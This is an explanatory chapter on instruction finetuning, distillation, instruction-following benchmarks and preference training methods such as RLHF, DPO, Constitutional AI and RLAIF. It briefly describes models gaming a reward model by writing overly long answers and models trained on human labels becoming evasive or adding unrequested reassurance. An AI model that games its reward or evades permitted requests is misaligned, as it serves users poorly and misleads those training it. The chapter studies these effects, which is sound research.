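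A developer can also take the answers from a stronger model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes an early example, Alpaca, which combined requests generated by the Self-Instruct method with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with web pages that people had written, had a model write a request that each page would answer, and kept the best pairs.

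Developers can also use rejection sampling to keep the best of their own model's answers, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the resulting SFT dataset contained about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of writing, role-playing and other general tasks.

Recent datasets combine several of these sources and cover more than chat. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) lists about 874 million tokens of training data for the instruct version of its Portuguese model. General instruction following makes up 80 per cent, and the rest includes structured output, mathematics and calls to outside tools. The data for *TrajLong* (2026) include complete records of a model handling customer-service conversations, searching the web and changing software. The loss excludes the tools' output as well as the user's messages.

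*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that too large a share of long reasoning examples made a model for mathematics and web search worse at following instructions. The team adjusted the mixture over several trials and kept only 58 per cent of 2.3 million candidate reasoning examples. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using strong models to rewrite simple requests into harder ones with extra constraints. Its supervised finetuning has a varied first phase and a second phase with much more mathematics and code, so part of this instruction finetuning is close to domain finetuning.

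A smaller, better dataset isn't always enough. LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, became well known for producing good chat answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selecting the best examples raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but gave worse results than the full dataset on a test of following exact instructions. A model probably has to train on many kinds of constraint before it can reliably follow new ones.

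### What imitation of a stronger model transfers

After Alpaca, many people thought that small open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by finetuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. In the first evaluations, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

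Tests with known answers contradicted this. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 20 per cent before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 per cent after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81 per cent of the time, up from 13, and GPT-4 rated 98 per cent of its answers authoritative in tone, up from 57. One reply about reinforcement learning had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

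Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same model's score from 20 to 27. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format rather than new knowledge.

Later results with reasoning models are more favourable. DeepSeek finetuned smaller models on R1's 800,000 examples, a method called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest. A model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47.0 per cent. Each answer is either right or wrong, so style can't explain the difference.

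The two results are compatible. DeepSeek's data contained many examples of the skill that the contest tests, with worked solutions as well as final answers. Qwen was also a much stronger base model than LLaMA. Imitation seems to transfer abilities that the data cover thoroughly and that the base model can nearly manage already, though neither experiment tests these two conditions separately.

Even successful distillation doesn't copy all of the teacher's behavior. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much models reason about a problem with how long people take on it. Models distilled from R1 matched the human pattern less well than their own base models did, and they didn't closely resemble R1 either. They had learned to write long reasoning, but not to write more of it on the problems where R1 would.

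The choice of teacher also matters, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to it. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) drew the conclusion in its title from trials on five small base models. In *Ministral 3* (2026), by contrast, the more capable teacher helped in the stages after pretraining, although a weaker one was better during pretraining. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with under a billion weights to summarise and label articles. The student of a reasoning model scored 76.2 on the content of its summaries, against 57.0 for the student of a non-reasoning model, but the two were about equally good at labelling.

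Students also pick up a teacher's behaviour. As Gudibande and colleagues trained models on more of ChatGPT's answers, the models produced less toxic text and learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT did. The effect can also be harmful. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary instruct models.

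### Following instructions without instruction data

If instruction finetuning works by teaching a model to connect requests with answers, it should fail without the requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by finetuning Llama 2 7B on the LIMA answers alone, with an empty user message before each one. This training raises only $p(y)$, the probability of answer $y$ whatever the request, while ordinary instruction finetuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given request $x$.

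The resulting model answered requests. A judge model rated its answers above those of a normally finetuned Llama 2 in 43.3 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4 per cent of its comparisons with the same finetuned model.

The explanation seems to be that the base model already connected requests with answers. It gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to some other request in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.4 per cent after instruction finetuning, so the training hadn't improved this ability. But the base model gave other kinds of text an even higher probability. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, it gives a recipe a relative weight of 1, an unrelated answer 0.1, and another request 50. The model will most likely write another request. If finetuning multiplies the weight of everything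 that looks like an answer by 1,000, the weights become 1,000, 100 and 50, and the recipe becomes the most likely output.

Hewitt and colleagues then finetuned models on requests and answers from one narrow task at a time. A model finetuned only on poems still explained in prose how the American states got their names. Its win rate against the normally finetuned model was 22.9 per cent, compared with 23.7 for training on school mathematics problems, 16.9 for Python code and 14.6 for recipes. The model trained on chess games had a win rate of only 2.1 per cent, because it answered nearly every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did so because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves.

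They even got a win rate of 24.4 per cent without any training, by adjusting the base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 specific tokens.

Llama 2's pretraining data may have contained instruction examples, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the training experiments with OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any. The results were similar. Web pages contain many questions with answers, though, so the ability may still have come from pretraining.

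*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) confirmed the main result with four newer base models and three datasets. The answer-only models also learned to refuse unsafe requests when their training data included refusals without the requests that had prompted them. But they met fewer of the detailed requirements in requests. On a test that checks each requirement separately, Llama 3.1 8B met 77 per cent after normal finetuning and 69 per cent after answer-only finetuning.

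Earlier evidence on how much the instructions matter is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN did much worse on unseen tasks when they removed the instructions from its training data. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, reduced the instructions to a description of the permitted outputs, and their models did about as well as those trained on the full text. In a setting with little training data, guessing from the permitted outputs scored 42.6 per cent, and instruction tuning scored 43 per cent. The results probably differ because only Kung and Peng's stripped examples indicated the form of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues' training answers were already in the conversational form that the test rewarded.

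These results show that instruction finetuning cannot be defined by its effect, because training on a thousand poems or recipes also makes a base model responsive. Breadth of data and the developer's purpose remain usable criteria. Breadth also improves the responses, since the narrowly trained models lost more than three quarters of their comparisons with the broadly trained one.

After domain finetuning, the law firm may find that its clause labeller also gives medical advice. Or the model may behave like the chess model and label everything, because its answers come from such a short list. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a narrowly finetuned model as thoroughly as a general chatbot before releasing it.

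### Checkable constraints and judged quality

Whether a model "follows instructions" depends partly on the measure. An and colleagues' answer-only models came close to normal ones when judges compared whole answers, but fell further behind when the test counted how many requirements an answer met. Of the most widely used measures, some compare whole answers and others count requirements.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only instructions a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9 per cent of prompts. A looser score also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes asterisks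 or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:".

Models soon did well on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench, with 58 new ones. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires French words at regular intervals. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks must also reflect difficulty, since they chose the new constraints to be challenging. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on what an answer must contain, and constraints that apply to only part of it.

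AlpacaEval measures general chat quality instead. A judge model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the win rate. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's normal answers with answers it gave when asked to be brief or detailed. Its win rate was 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be brief and 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

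Their correction fits a formula to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + d_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $q$ is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $d_x$ allows for the difficulty of the request. The corrected score sets the length term to zero. If $q$ and $d_x$ are zero, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the formula predicts a win 68 per cent of the time, and the correction lowers this to 50. The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of scores between brief and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6 per cent. It also made the ranking of models agree better with people's votes on the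 website Chatbot Arena.

A program that counts words doesn't measure an essay's quality, and a judge can like an essay that ignores the word limit, so the program's scores and the judge's can move in opposite directions. Pyatkin and colleagues demonstrated this with Tülu 3, an open model that had already had preference training. They trained it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program checked the constraints, and training made the successful answers more probable.

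| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Same model after RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Same model after RLVR with a quality score added | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base model after RLVR on constraints | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

RLVR made Tülu much better at meeting constraints and worse at answering. One model, given a problem about flower prices and a list of words to include, repeated the words in bold and never worked out the price. The Qwen model, which had no finetuning besides RLVR, is the extreme case. It scored higher than the original Tülu on both constraint tests but lost almost every comparison of chat quality.

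To limit the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which predicts how highly a judge would rate an answer. An answer that met its constraints earned an extra point if the reward model rated it above a threshold, and lost half a point if it didn't. This restored most of Tülu's chat quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

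## Alignment methods: learning from preferences

In preference training, a person or another model compares answers to the same request. The reward model that restored most of Tülu's chat quality is a typical tool for this kind of training.

### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

In the discharge note example, SFT on a well-written letter to the patient makes that letter more probable. It doesn't indicate whether the model's own usual answer, which is accurate but written in a doctor's language, is almost as good as the letter or much worse. A comparison between the two does, and because the model wrote at least one of the answers, training on the comparison addresses a fault the model really has.

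Comparisons are also easier to collect than example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity seldom have one correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. For example, a patient can pick the clearer of two letters without being able to write either.

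Another drawback of imitation is that it copies frequencies. If half the answers in an SFT dataset repeat a popular misconception, the loss is lowest when the model repeats it half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Training on the preferences of a judge who consistently prefers the correct answer pushes the misconception's probability well below one half.

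An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues also shows how much the rejected answers matter. They used Reddit posts, each with two summaries, one of which people had marked as better. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), their own method, used both summaries in each pair, and GPT-4 then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time. The preferred summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, so it had little to learn by imitating them. SFT on summaries by a much better writer would probably have helped more.

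A single comparison carries at most one bit of information and does not record the reason for the choice. Comparisons are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, where random choices would agree on 50 per cent. Preference training therefore needs tens of thousands of comparisons and a way to combine them.

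### Turning choices into scores

The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

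where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $A$ scores 1.5 and $B$ scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the judge prefers $A$ with a probability of 73 per cent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt, and a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. OpenAI dealt with this by shifting its scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

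A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been swapped for one that produces a single number. If $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss, but the model now predicts the judge's choice instead of the next token. With the scores above, the loss is 0.313 if the judge chose $A$ and 1.313 if the judge chose $B$. Training on a choice of $B$, to which the model gave the lower probability, would pull the two scores together.

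The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all judges share one set of scores. If half the judges strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the best fit gives both kinds of answer equal scores, which describes none of the judges. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring such differences can bias the scores, and describe newer reward models that also take information about the individual judge as input. A developer using these models still has to decide whose preferences to train on.

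### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train the main one. OpenAI's version, which produced the InstructGPT models, became the standard recipe. OpenAI started from GPT-3, finetuned it on answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then took four steps:

1. The finetuned model wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.
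2. Contractors ranked the answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
3. A reward model with six billion weights learned to predict the contractors' choices, using the loss above.
4. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody had to judge these answers.

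To test whether its reward model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors, OpenAI divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

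In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward for the policy's answers to prompts from the training set. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In practice, the program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer. For example, if an answer has a reward of 2 and is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, then with $\beta = 0.5$ its reward after the penalty is $2 - 0.5 \times 3.0 = 0.5$.

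The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Suppose the contractors saw answers of 50 to 150 words and usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model might then give its highest scores to answers of 1,000 words, even though no contractor read an answer that long. Without a penalty, the policy would soon write such answers. But the penalty also restrains good changes, because it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved.

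In *Training Overview*, Lambert explains how RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program might learn to balance a pole through a long series of small movements. In RLHF, the whole answer normally counts as one action and earns one reward, and the episode then ends. The policy also starts as a capable language model, whereas a pole-balancing program starts with random behaviour.

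SFT can adjust the weights directly because the loss is a smooth function of the probabilities the model gives to a fixed answer. In RLHF, the policy picks discrete tokens and the reward depends on the finished text, so training cannot backpropagate the reward through those tokens to the weights. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The policy generates an answer, and the program subtracts the expected reward for that prompt from the reward the answer earned. The difference is called the advantage. If the expected reward was 0.5 and the answer earned 1.2, the advantage is 0.7. The update makes the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

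OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains another network, the value model, to predict the expected reward, and it limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

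where "clip" replaces any value outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising the token's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain. This limit starts afresh with each batch, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty always refers to the same frozen model and restrains the total.

PPO takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together, and the policy must keep generating new answers. For OpenAI the extra compute was worthwhile, as its contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of an SFT model of the same size 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI also trained the final version on some pretraining text during step 4, to limit the loss of other abilities.

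### The best possible policy

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training aims at whatever algorithm a developer uses. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The sum on the right would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that. Call the resulting distribution $q$. The objective then equals

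$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

Nothing the policy does can change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $q$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Preference training with this objective thus reweights the reference model's answers. Suppose only two answers are possible: a vague one with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a clear one with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the vague answer keeps its weight of 0.8, and the clear answer gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.478$. Dividing both by their total of 2.278 gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65.

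The best policy still gives the worse answer a third of the time because the penalty for never giving that answer is high. A policy that always gave the clear answer would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of $0.5 \times \log 5 = 0.805$, for a total of 0.195. That is slightly below the reference model's score of 0.2 before preference training, and far below the optimum of 0.412. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the clear answer's probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 0.999.

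If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, because the reward only multiplies the reference model's probability by a finite number. Language models almost never give a probability of exactly zero, but they give most texts a tiny one. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer with a probability of one in a billion would need a reward about 10 points higher than the alternatives to become as likely as all of them combined. Reinforcement learning also can only reward answers that the policy writes, and the policy would almost never write this one. This is one reason preference training normally follows instruction finetuning, which makes reasonable answers common enough to sample.

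### DPO: training on the pairs directly

The formula for the best policy would be easy to use if a developer could calculate $Z(x)$. But $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many. DPO avoids the calculation by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

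Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward function, and the ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference model reveals which one, up to a constant for each prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an answer, where $\pi$ is now the policy in training. Putting $\beta\Delta(y)$ in place of the reward turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss:

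$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

The developer can minimise this loss with ordinary gradient descent, as in SFT. This requires no reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer is 7.4 times as probable as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected answer is 37 per cent as probable (a log-ratio of −1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.554$.

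Each update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update's strength depends on how wrong the policy still is and is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the difference, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 in the example. It would be 0.57 if the two log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

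The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, a weakness that Lambert calls a subtle risk in *Lecture 6*. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 therefore give the same loss, 0.554, as +2 and −1. In the first case, both answers have become less probable, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Lambert shows a training run of an OLMo model with about a billion weights, in which the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept widening while the probability of the preferred answers could still drift down.

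In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When both methods started from the same six-billion-weight model, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. The evidence on conversation was weaker, because the only PPO model they could find for it did no better than its base model. They therefore compared DPO with sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well. The models were small, and these results don't settle which method is better for large ones.

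DPO's simplicity still mattered. According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO came out in May 2023, and most open models called "aligned" had only had SFT. Developers took until the autumn to find suitable data and settings, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made preference training common outside the large companies. Researchers have since published many variants of the loss. SimPO, for example, drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers gain no automatic advantage. Lambert thinks the choice of variant matters far less than the base model and the data.

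### Fresh samples and fixed pairs

DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, but PPO trains on answers the policy has just generated, while DPO normally trains on pairs collected beforehand. Suppose every pair in a dataset contrasts a clear summary of a post with a vague one. During training, the policy may develop an unrelated fault, such as repeating the post's title in every sentence. DPO cannot correct this fault because no pair contains it. With PPO, the fault appears in the samples as soon as it becomes common, and the reward model can give those summaries low scores.

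This only works if the reward model detects the fault. A reward model trained once on the reference model's answers can score new answers, but this adds no new preference judgements, and the scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe such a reward model as "stale" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The direct remedy is to repeat the whole cycle with comparisons of the current policy's answers. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT, though most of the comparisons used answers from the SFT models.

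The two methods also control the KL divergence differently. PPO measures it on every batch, and some developers adjust $\beta$ during training. In DPO, $\beta$ and the dataset together determine the target policy, but the method doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model on answers outside the dataset.

Liu, Shi and Sun conclude from theory that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the Bradley-Terry assumptions are wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the judges' preferences well. DPO did better than PPO in one test on unfamiliar prompts, even though PPO can also train on prompts that have no comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues gave their Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent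 for PPO's. This single test gives no sign that DPO's summaries were tied to the style of Reddit posts.

Developers can also combine the approaches by sampling new answers from the current policy, having a model judge them, and running DPO on the resulting pairs. Lambert lists several models from 2025 that used DPO or a related method, including SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which trained on partly fresh data. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and suspects that most large laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

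### Constitutional AI

None of the losses above requires the judge to be human. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with those of a language model guided by a short list of written principles, the "constitution". Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for RLHF with an AI judge.

Their procedure starts with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, which will also help with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then prompt the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they prompt it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan. They repeated the critique and revision four times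 for each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

Bai and colleagues then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The first half of Constitutional AI is therefore SFT used for alignment. Large models revised their answers almost as well without critiques. Bai and colleagues also found that many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, but they kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, though it made the revisions more varied.

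The second half is RLAIF. The finetuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a judge model receives both answers and a principle for choosing between them. One such principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers become the training label for a reward model.

These soft labels carry more information than a record of which response won. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B. If the label recorded only that A won, a larger difference would always lower the loss. Soft labels worked much better in Bai and colleagues' tests. When they had the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for every choice, and the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.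 They fixed this by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which keeps the score difference that minimises the loss below 0.41.

People still played a large part in the process. The researchers trained the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, and they wrote the principles and the examples in the judge's prompts.

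Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained with human judgements of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the new model, because workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who supplied the older judgements had often rewarded evasive answers, and the models trained on those judgements became evasive. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI judges harm better than a person with the same instructions. A practical benefit of the method is that a developer who changes their mind about evasiveness can rewrite a principle and generate new labels without paying people for tens of thousands of new comparisons.

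A model trained on AI judgements can still be overtrained. After too much reinforcement learning, it could become harsh towards users or add the same reassurance to most of its answers.

### Comparing AI judges with human ones

Bai and colleagues didn't compare human and AI judgements under the same conditions, but Lee and colleagues did. They trained the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family in two ways that differed only in the source of the preference labels. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the AI labels came from a large PaLM 2 model. Since language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, Lee and colleagues had the judge consider every pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. People then compared the trained models' answers:

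| Comparison | Summaries: first-named model preferred (%) | Helpful dialogue: first-named model preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71 | 63 |
| RLHF against SFT | 73 | 64 |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50 | 52 |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74 | 66 |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately and judged 88 per cent of RLAIF's answers harmless, 76 per cent of RLHF's and 64 per cent of the SFT model's. RLAIF and RLHF made answers longer, which may have influenced the raters, but both still beat SFT after a correction for length. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

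The "direct" version has no reward model. Instead, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, which avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the model being trained changes. Lee and colleagues used a small judge, which in the dialogue task was the same checkpoint that training started from. People still preferred the trained model's answers 66 per cent of the time. The model improved without a stronger model to learn from, which suggests that models can often recognise better answers than they usually write.

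The experiment covered only summaries and conversation, where a fluent model is a reasonable judge. It also doesn't show that AI labels remove the need for human labels entirely, because the PaLM 2 judges were already instruction-finetuned.

Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback has since become the default. Lee and colleagues estimated that it cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human, and less than one cent from a model such as GPT-4o. At those prices, a dataset the size of Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons would cost roughly $180,000 to $1.8 million with human labels and less than $2,000 with model labels.

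Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Noise is easier to deal with because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If a judge model always favours long answers or answers it wrote itself, the model trained on its labels only learns that bias more precisely as labels are added. But the human labels in Bai and colleagues' work were also biased, since the crowdworkers consistently rewarded evasion. Developers therefore have to check both human and AI labels for consistent biases.

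Later research on a wider range of tasks, including reasoning, found that results were best when a model judged most comparisons and people judged the hard ones. Frontier companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and no published study has shown how much of it they need. Some researchers have built specialised judge models, but few documented training recipes use them, because the best general models are already good judges.

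### Rewards without a preference judge

RLVR, which Pyatkin and colleagues used for checkable instructions, needs neither a judge nor a reward model, because a program checks the answers. Developers use it most for mathematics and code. A correct answer might earn 1 and a wrong one 0. RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, and the developer still has to choose an algorithm for the updates. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does away with PPO's value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

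$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO also works with scores from a reward model, and PPO also works with rewards from a program. Tülu 3 had a short RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts after preference training, whereas DeepSeek made RLVR the main part of R1's training.

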